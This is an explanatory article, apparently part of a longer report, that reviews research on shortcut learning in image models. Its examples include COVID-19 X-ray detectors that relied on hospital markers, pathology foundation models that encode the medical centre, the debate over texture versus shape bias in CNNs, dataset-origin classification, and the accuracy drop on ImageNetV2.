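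To find out what the networks used, the researchers made heatmaps of the most influential pixels. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million, and the positive image's odds fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive ones, raised its odds by a factor of about 700.

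These results are for individual images, so they show that a marker can change the answer but not how often it does. The networks had probably also learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and it changed the markers and borders but also made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of COVID-19.

### When an external test shares the shortcut

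A model can rely on a shortcut and still pass external validation if the shortcut also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found the difference in patients' positions in both of their datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from hospitals outside their training data. A model that recognises sex, for example, will do better than chance at both hospitals if men are more likely to test positive at both.

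They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance, since half of it disappeared in the external test and shortcuts present in both datasets may explain part of the rest. That seems plausible, but they did not measure how large that part is.

Chest drains are a clearer example of a shortcut that could work almost everywhere. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), so X-rays that show a pneumothorax often show a drain too. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that had learned to detect drains might miss a pneumothorax in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. Those patients need a diagnosis most. Tests on X-rays from other hospitals would not reveal the problem if those hospitals also use drains.

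Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that had an AUC of 0.940 for pneumothorax on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They then looked for the same gap in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on X-rays and medical text. A simple classifier built on MedCLIP's final layer had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap. In the later layers, classifier confidence also varied with whether the image showed a drain, which Pedersen and colleagues interpret as a sign of a shortcut.

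The evidence from MedCLIP is weak, partly because the labels are unreliable. For patients without a pneumothorax, software had labelled whether a drain was present. When the researchers inspected five images, they found drains in three that the software had labelled as having none. Another public collection they used contained a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

### Contrast and sharpness

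Some shortcuts affect the whole image, so developers can't crop them out as they can a marker. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied contrast and sharpness in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. Both depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the software that processes the image. A radiologist may notice that one image is slightly softer than another, but would not treat that as a sign of COVID-19.

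Zhang and colleagues built networks that could detect only differences in contrast or sharpness. They randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays into two groups and changed the contrast or sharpness of one group. Because none of the X-rays showed disease, a network trained to separate the groups had to use the change. They then tested the networks on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months. The networks could barely distinguish the two classes (AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56), but separated them perfectly after the researchers altered the images in one class.

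Next, they applied the networks to COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists. The sharpness network had an AUC of 0.84 for COVID-19 and the contrast network had 0.81, although neither had been trained to recognise any disease. On three datasets compiled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these datasets, from Spain, included some of the same kind of data that DeGrave and colleagues had used, but here the positive and negative images came from the same group of hospitals.

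Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary COVID-19 detector on COVIDx and another on the similarly sized Henry Ford data. The table gives both detectors' AUCs.

| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Wisconsin | Spain | Several US institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COVIDx** | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| **Henry Ford** | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The detector with a perfect score did little better than guessing on other datasets, while the one with a mediocre score performed almost as well on them as it had before. The datasets also differ in other ways, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues list age, sex and race among the patient characteristics that could serve as shortcuts.

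The contrast network also separated real X-rays from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.95. The synthetic images came from a generative model and look convincing to people, so a developer who used them to add examples of a rare disease could introduce a new shortcut without noticing.

### Images with the organ removed

A direct way to test whether a model needs the diseased organ is to remove it from the image. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of Truth* (2025), using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs). Some networks were trained on whole images, others on images with the lungs blacked out, and others on images of the lungs alone. In a stricter version, they blacked out a rectangle around the lungs that covers most of the image.

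Even networks trained only on images without this rectangle did well on new images that also lacked it. Their lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. This may be partly because the rest of the image reveals something about the patient, such as age and sex, which are related to disease. But a simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks must have used other information as well.

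For networks trained on whole images, Sourget and colleagues report an AUC for effusion of 0.86 on images without lungs and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on images of the lungs alone. A pair of lungs cut out against a black background is very unlike anything in the training data, which may have caused some of the errors, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that the networks ignored the lungs. When the researchers kept the whole rectangle around the lungs, including the heart and the edges of the lungs, the AUC was 0.91. Effusion collects around the lungs, so some signs of it may lie just outside their outline.

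To check whether signs of disease remained, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 images. The images with the lungs removed contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are missing. The resident also struggled with whole images without knowing the beam's direction or anything about the patient, and one reader is a small sample. Still, finding only two of 35 cases suggests that the networks relied mostly on things a radiologist would not use.

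Some of these were easy to identify. One heatmap for enlarged heart highlighted a pacemaker, which many heart patients have, as well as the heart itself. Other heatmaps highlighted areas near the edge of the image that appeared to contain nothing of interest. The networks did not transfer well to American X-rays. Those trained on images without the lungs had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, and those trained on whole images had 0.56 to 0.72. Training on the lungs alone did not solve the problem, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.60.

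The same test can also miss a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues repeated it on photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained without the disc performed close to chance, and those trained on the disc alone did best, as one would hope. But when they slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only the glaucoma images, the disc-only network's AUC rose to 1.0. The network apparently responded to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. A heatmap would not have exposed this shortcut, because it would have shown the network using the right part of the eye.

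### Predicting beer and beans from knees

The previous examples involved real diseases, but researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, chose a target that should leave no sign in the image. In a *Scientific Reports* study, they trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they used over 25,000 X-rays. The networks did better than chance, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a commentary on the language of AI, describes their accuracy as moderate.

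According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the researchers attribute the networks' success to traces of the clinic, such as differences in equipment and markers. If people at one clinic drink less beer than people at another, recognising the clinic helps to predict who drinks it. Some of the success might also come from real differences in the knees, since bones and diets both change with age. In either case, the X-ray contains no direct evidence of the patient's diet.

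Attempts to remove the shortcuts had little success. Dartmouth Health quotes Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, as saying that a network prevented from using one cue would learn another that it had previously ignored. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Good predictions are therefore not enough to establish that an AI has discovered a new sign of disease in the body.

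### Adding mammograms from other hospitals

Adding data from more places can recreate the problem of the COVID-19 detectors. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with 5,997 examinations from a breast screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, of which only 149 were suspicious. A classifier trained on these data had an AUC of 0.737 on new examinations from the programme.

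To give the classifier more examples of abnormal tissue, they added cases from a Chinese collection and from an American collection of scanned film. Every image they took from these two collections was abnormal. The AUC on the Canadian test set fell to 0.644 with the Chinese cases, 0.640 with the American ones and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, the classifier had caught 66% of suspicious images, and this fell to between 53% and 55%.

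The researchers had processed all the images in the same way, removing the background and any labels, cropping each picture to the breast, turning every breast to face the same way and rescaling the brightness. Even so, a classifier built on the same pre-trained network identified the source of an image almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues argue that the cancer classifier learned to recognise the source instead of the disease.

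One of their own results is hard to reconcile with the idea that the classifiers treated foreign images as abnormal. Such classifiers should have excelled on test sets in which some of the abnormal images came from the added collections and all the normal ones came from Canada. The Chinese collection has about twelve times as many patients as the Canadian one has suspicious cases, so if the test set had similar proportions, the AUC should have been above 0.9, but it was 0.653. The study shows that adding the cases did harm and that traces of the source survived the processing, but not that the traces caused the harm. The added cases were mostly obvious abnormalities, whereas those in a screening programme are often subtle, and that difference may have mattered more.

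### Foundation models that encode the hospital

Many developers now start with a foundation model instead of training a medical model from scratch. The foundation model has already learned from a very large collection of images, usually without diagnostic labels. It converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings. If the embeddings contain traces of the hospital an image came from, every classifier built on them could use those traces.

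de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models for pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories stain tissue to make its structure visible, and the result varies with the procedure, the staining fluid and the scanner. The test set was 2,000 small images of five types of cancer from five medical centres. For each image, the researchers found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and computed a robustness index:

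R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

They added up each count over all the images before dividing. An index above 1 means the cancer type influences the embeddings more than the centre does. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from its embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the cancer type. The index probably understates the differences between models, because ten images came from each slide, and neighbours from the same slide share both cancer type and centre.

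An embedding can contain information that a classifier never uses, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre made no difference, one in five would come from the same centre as the image. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did, so the classifier was in effect matching images by centre.

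More training data seems to help, but it has not removed the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison of 20 pathology models, in which those trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692) but none was fully robust. Correcting stain colours and adjusting the embeddings for each centre did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes how this could affect a diagnosis. If one institution supplies mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, a classifier can use the stain or the scanner to separate them. Researchers are now trying to remove these traces of the centre through further training. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), for example, fine-tunes ten models and measures the effect on tissue from 34 centres.

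### Research models and deployed products

None of these experiments tested a product in clinical use. Zech, Zhang, Sourget and their colleagues trained their own networks, as did the researchers who studied knees and mammograms. DeGrave and colleagues trained theirs the way published COVID-19 detectors were trained, and the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, describes those detectors as potential tools. The experiments show that ordinary methods and widely used datasets can produce these shortcuts, but they do not show how many of the products hospitals have bought rely on them. A company may have trained its product on better data or tested it at more hospitals.

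The pathology models and MedCLIP are closer to clinical use because their developers have released them for others to build on. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents software for auditing embeddings, warns that as hospitals adopt pre-trained models, a shortcut in one model can spread to many tools. A hospital that compares two products built on the same foundation model may find that they agree even when both are responding to the scanner.

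## Do image models recognise objects by texture rather than shape?

The medical models relied on marks of the hospital or the machine, which are not part of the disease. Texture, by contrast, belongs to the object itself. Wrinkled grey skin, for example, is good evidence of an elephant. But people identify most objects by shape, so if a model relies on texture, a picture can look clear to a person and still lack the texture the model uses to recognise the object.

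The claim that models recognise objects by texture comes from an experiment on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters and combine the results over many layers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested CNNs on pictures that give one object the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

### The cue-conflict experiment

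The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur, while textures for manufactured objects were usually many copies of the same object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

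They then used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture but gives it the surface patterns of another. They made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total, and left out of the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The brief exposure and the noise limited them to a first impression, which makes the comparison with a CNN fairer. They were told there was no right or wrong answer.

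The score is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. Those pictures contain little or no texture, but they are also very unlike the training photographs, and either difference could have caused the failures. They tried to remove this ambiguity with style transfer, which keeps the pictures closer to natural photographs.

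The test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and its shape score ignores answers that match neither. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) ran the test on their own ResNet-50, which named the shape for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture for 48.4%. Its shape score is therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%, which leaves out the roughly 40% of pictures for which the network named neither.

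### Training matters more than architecture

A CNN can learn to recognise objects by shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape over the texture 81% of the time. It also coped better than a ResNet-50 trained on the original pictures with most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, but not with blur. Neither network had seen these distortions in training.

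Training on ordinary ImageNet does little to make a network learn overall shape. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of most objects, had the correct label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

Hermann and colleagues looked for the parts of ordinary training that produce the texture bias. One is random cropping, which means training on random portions of each picture, sometimes as small as 8% of its area. Such a crop may show plenty of fur but no outline. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape score from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other changes to the training pictures had a larger combined effect. Each row of the table adds to the changes in the row above.

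| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard, with random crops** | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| **Colour distortion, blur and noise added** | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| **Crops of at least 64% of the picture** | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| **Stronger changes and longer training** | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The last network recognises more sketches but fewer ordinary photographs. A developer who chooses between these networks by ImageNet accuracy would pick one that mostly follows texture.

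Architecture had much less influence. Replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism used in transformers, lowered the shape score only from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. SimCLR, a way of training without labels, gave a score of 37.0%, but ordinary training with labels gave 40.4% when the pictures were altered in the same way, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's gain.

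The networks also retained information about shape, though it seldom determined their answers. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity in one of the last layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The classifier correctly named the shape in 66.2% of the conflict pictures, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

### Objections to the pictures and the score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of the conflict experiment:

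- The texture pictures contain more than texture. They also carry colour and pieces of shape, so a "chair" texture may include recognisable parts of chairs.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. A CNN adds up evidence from all over the picture, so this favours texture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that show the outlines of the objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

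A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the second criticism. They cut textures into the silhouettes of other objects and left the background white, and the networks' preference for texture weakened. The third criticism is plausible but untested. People who were told to ignore shape and click on the texture still strongly favoured shape, but they used the same icons. Burgert's own study replaced the icons with words but did not include conflict pictures.

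There is also evidence that many of the pictures are unclear. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. People may answer with the shape because they cannot tell what the texture is meant to be.

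Kim and colleagues then made clearer pictures of shape and texture for 20 new categories and scored models by how highly they ranked the correct label. On a scale from 0 (all shape) to 1 (all texture), a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures, so the size of the bias depends a great deal on the pictures. The score of 0.49 does not show that the network has no preference, because the researchers chose ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral.

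The score can also mislead. As Kim and colleagues point out, a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A model can therefore appear to get better at recognising shapes when it has only become worse at recognising textures.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model gets credit only if it names both, so it has to use the arrangement. Training on repainted pictures greatly raised the shape score in the conflict test but had little or no effect on this one. Of two transformers with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, one named both animals in 23.6% of pairs, and the other,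 which had learned from pictures paired with text, did so in 77.8%.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose a different test, which is to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and see how much accuracy falls. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- To remove global shape, the overall layout of the object, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
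- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide.
- To remove texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The table shows what share of their accuracy on the original photographs people and models kept. CLIP is a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text.

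| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| **ResNet-50, standard training** | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| **ResNet-50, newer training** | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| **ConvNeXt V2, a newer CNN** | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| **EfficientNet, another CNN** | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| **CLIP** | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

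Shuffling leaves the texture inside each tile untouched, so a model that recognised objects by texture alone should lose little accuracy on the shuffled pictures. The standard ResNet-50 lost 72%, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape. Newer training, with more varied pictures and a longer schedule, prevented much of this loss. Elaborate training does not always help, however, since EfficientNet also had it and kept only 24% of its accuracy. CLIP's accuracy came closest to that of people, but it may fail on different pictures.

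The exact figures depend on choices in the method. A model's answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When the researchers scored the model's top answer instead, whatever its probability, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape, rather than 28%.

Shuffling also adds straight seams between the tiles. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew similar seams on unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% when the tiles were shuffled. So, at least on fine grids, the seams account for a good part of the loss, but not all of it. People may find the seams easier to ignore.

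The 16 categories are also broad, and telling one breed of dog from another probably takes more surface detail than telling a dog from a boat. When the researchers repeated the test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept only 62% of its accuracy on average without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

### Are the two losses comparable?

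When an image is altered to suppress a cue, the model's drop in accuracy depends on how much it uses that cue and on how much useful information the alteration destroys. Cutting a picture into 36 tiles and shuffling them might destroy more information than smoothing it does. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this by measuring the information loss separately.

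They describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. A high J means that the categories are easy to tell apart. The damage done by an alteration is then

damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

For example, if J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to remove texture and warped them to disturb shape, at many strengths, then compared blurs and warps that did equal damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from the blurs, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

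This reverses Burgert's ranking, but the two studies used different alterations. Warping bends an object while leaving its neighbouring parts connected, so it may damage local shape less than cutting the picture into tiles. Blur is also less selective than Burgert's filter. On Burgert's measure, a blur of this kind preserved 66% of the shape information in a picture, while the filter preserved 80%. A network that depends on small edges would lose accuracy under blur even if it ignored texture. The measure of damage also relies on hand-designed measurements, which may not capture what a trained network can extract. Neither study therefore settles whether texture or shape matters more overall, though both are consistent with a strong dependence on fine detail.

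### Preferring a cue and depending on it

A model can prefer texture when texture and shape conflict without needing texture in ordinary pictures. Suppose a model gives each label 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape, then picks the label with the most points. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the model picks "elephant", and it picks the label that matches the texture in every such conflict. But if the texture is removed from an ordinary picture of a cat, "cat" still has 2 points and no other label has any, so the model loses no accuracy.

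The two measurements predict different failures. A model that prefers a cue can fail when that cue is misleading, such as zebra stripes on a sofa, and a model that depends on a cue can fail when it is missing, for example when fog or a low-quality camera hides an object's surface. With the hospital marker described earlier, the first failure can occur at a site that places the marker at random, and the second at a site that doesn't use one.

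Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for misleading textures in ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify with high confidence. Over 90% of the photographs had a texture other than the one a model most associates with the correct label. For example, some photographs that a ResNet-50 labelled "honeycomb" show unrelated objects with similar patterns.

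A preference for texture would produce this kind of error, but the evidence is partly circular. Hoak and colleagues identified the texture in a photograph by comparing the model's outputs for the photograph with its outputs for pure textures. If the model misclassifies a photograph as a honeycomb, this method will therefore tend to assign it a texture that the model also classifies as a honeycomb, whatever caused the mistake. When people chose among four textures for ordinary ImageNet photographs, they agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

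### Medical and satellite images

The most useful cue also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-50, on five medical datasets and five datasets of aerial or satellite images, and repeated their test.

The medical models lost much of their accuracy without colour. This makes sense for stained tissue, blood cells and skin, where colour helps with diagnosis, but not for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Texture mattered for tissue and blood cells and much less for skin and retinas, so an average over medical images hides large differences. For tissue slides, dependence on colour could make a model more vulnerable to differences in staining between laboratories.

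The models for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the others did, and also on colour. Fields and residential areas have distinctive surface patterns but often no fixed outline, so texture is arguably the right cue for them. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the performance lost when texture or colour was removed, in some cases by up to 20%. The bias therefore depends on pretraining as well as on what the images show.

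### What survives of the original claim

The original observation has held up. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify the conflict pictures by texture, while people tend to classify them by shape. Newer networks also show the preference for texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds it in standard image models on a new set of conflict pictures, and finds that adding language to the training shifts them towards shape. But the gap between 22% and 96% probably exaggerates the difference, because the pictures give texture an advantage and people often cannot identify the textures.

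CNNs need local shape as well as texture to recognise ordinary objects, so the broader claim that they use texture rather than shape does not hold. Their bias towards texture comes largely from how developers train them. Standard networks seem to depend on fine detail, whether texture or small pieces of outline, much more than people do.

Smoothing the surfaces in photographs reduced people's accuracy on the 16 broad categories by 2% and the standard ResNet-50's by 20%. Someone who easily recognises the object in a smoothed photograph has little reason to suspect that the network might not, so appearance is a poor guide to what the network will recognise.

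## Can people see the differences that models respond to?

A person can check an input only for differences that people can see. The networks described earlier could almost always tell which hospital an X-ray came from, but those results do not show how well a person would do. The most direct comparison of people and networks uses ordinary images from the internet.

### Naming the source of a photograph

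In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three collections an image came from. YFCC comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, while CC and DataComp contain images and captions from across the web. Liu and He chose these collections because they are large and varied, which should make them hard to tell apart. After training on a million images from each, the network correctly identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

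As a check, they split a single collection at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It did no better than guessing on new images, so the first network must have found real differences between the collections.

Twenty volunteers, all researchers with a background in machine learning, then tried the original task. Each classified 100 images, with no time limit, and could browse the labelled training images as often as they liked. They averaged 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%. The 14 who had done research in computer vision did no better than the others.

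The volunteers found some useful clues, since 45.4% of their 2,000 answers were correct, well above chance. They mentioned scenery in YFCC, clothing in CC, and products on white backgrounds in DataComp. Some also relied on the presence of people, which doesn't help much because all three collections contain people. Nine of the computer vision researchers estimated how well a network would do, and seven said 80% or 90%, so they expected it to find differences that they could not see themselves.

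The comparison is not quite even, because the network was trained on three million labelled images, more than any volunteer could browse. When Liu and He trained it on only 10,000 images per collection, without the usual random cropping and other alterations, it scored 43.2%, about the same as the people. With those alterations and the same number of images, it scored over 70%.

### The traces that resizing leaves

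Liu and He also tested whether the network relied on faint marks such as those left by compression. When they trained and tested networks on images they had blurred, recoloured or added noise to, accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. It was still 68.4% when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than faint marks, and presumably something about what the pictures show.

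In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute this. A network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million in a ResNet-50, had scored 72.4% in Liu and He's tests, while experts scored 45.4%. The result puzzled Saleknia and Sabokrou because a network that small seems unlikely to understand pictures better than people do.

They attribute this to differences in image size between the collections. Developers usually resize every image to the same dimensions before training, in this case 224 by 224 pixels, but the original size leaves an acquisition trace. Shrinking an image that is 640 pixels wide combines about eight old pixels into each new one, which gives a crisp result. Enlarging an image that is 100 pixels wide fills the gaps with values calculated from neighbouring pixels, which gives a smoother result. Blur and noise may weaken this trace without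 removing it.

Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs on the same task, and these scored between 84.2% and 86.5%. They used only 10,000 images per collection, but the networks had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. This makes the comparison with people fairer, since people also come to the task knowing how to recognise objects. The researchers then ran several tests of their explanation:

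- They generated meaningless textures of different sizes and gave them to the networks. Of 1,000 textures 100 pixels wide, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp, the most common source of images that size. Of 1,000 textures 640 pixels wide, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC, which has more images of that size than the others.
- They shrank every image to 112 pixels and enlarged it to 224, so that all the images had gone through the same final step. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.
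- They shrank each image to 224 pixels, returned it to its original size and subtracted the original, which leaves only the detail lost in resizing. Networks trained on these leftovers scored 88% to 89%, better than on the images themselves.

The textures are the clearest evidence, because they have no content that could indicate a source. The second test is harder to interpret, because shrinking an image to 112 pixels also destroys detail unrelated to its original size. The third test shows that the lost detail identifies the collection, but a network trained on ordinary resized images never receives that detail. Together, the tests make it likely that original size accounts for much, but not all, of the 84.7%.

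To estimate how much the content of the pictures differs, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a model trained on unlabeled images. They sorted the images into three groups by the similarity of their DINOv2 embeddings, without using the collections' names. When they matched the groups to the collections as well as possible, 46.95% of the images were in the right group. This is close to the volunteers' score, but Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute the closeness to chance or to different kinds of mistake.

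They conclude that the content differs far less than the networks' accuracy suggests. But grouping finds only the most prominent differences among images, so it can miss a smaller one that separates the collections well. A simple classifier trained on the same embeddings scored higher, at 66.9%. Some of that gain may come from traces of size, so it is uncertain how much content contributes.

Saleknia and Sabokrou's reply changes what the networks seem to have detected, but it supports the point that people can miss differences networks use. It shows nine images from YFCC and CC at their relative sizes, beside a chart of the sizes typical of each collection, and describes identifying an image's collection this way as almost trivial. Saleknia and Sabokrou did not measure how well people do with these aids, but anyone can see that one picture is larger than another. Resizing turns that visible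 difference into a slight change in how neighbouring pixels relate, which networks can still use. A few of Liu and He's volunteers listed high or low resolution among their clues, so people may notice the extreme cases.

### A detectable difference may be harmless

A model trained on one set of images may still work on another, even if a network can tell the two sets apart. Saleknia and Sabokrou used software to enlarge DataComp images and add plausible fine detail. A network learned to tell the enlarged versions from the originals with 95.4% accuracy, although both show the same objects. A model that recognises those objects would do worse on the enlarged versions only if it relied on something the software changed.

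Liu and He found signs that the differences between their collections matter. They trained a separate network on each of six collections to match altered copies of the same picture, then measured each network's loss on all six. On every collection, the network trained on it had the lowest loss. On DataComp images, for example, the loss was 1.77 for the network trained on DataComp and 2.67 for the one trained on YFCC.

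The loss was only 1.79 for a network trained on LAION, which comes from the same archive of web pages as DataComp. Networks are also less accurate at telling these two collections apart. When Liu and He tested all 20 possible groups of three collections, accuracy was below 80% only in the four groups that contained both DataComp and LAION. So in this case, the collections that were harder to tell apart were also closer substitutes in training. But the matching task is different from recognising objects, and a higher matching loss doesn't translate directly into more errors.

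### A careful copy of ImageNet

Conversely, accuracy can fall even when the new images seem to be of the same kind as the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals, then hired online workers to pick out the ones that showed each object, giving them nearly the same instructions as before. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

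Every model tested did worse on the new images. On ImageNetV2, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models. The best model on the original images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance variation in the choice of images could explain a difference of one or two points at most.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, because of small differences in how people had selected them. Another suspected cause of the drop in accuracy was that developers had gradually tuned their models to the original test images, which the field had reused for years. Recent models should then have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

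They supported this by building two more versions from the same Flickr pictures. At least ten workers had judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who picked it as an example of its class. The average for the original ImageNet images was 0.71.

| Rule for choosing the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Match the original selection frequencies** | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
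| **Take only images with a frequency of at least 0.7** | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| **Take the images with the highest frequencies** | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures from one website, yet average accuracy on the first and last sets differs by 14 points. A developer who looked through a few pages of either would see ordinary photographs of the right objects.

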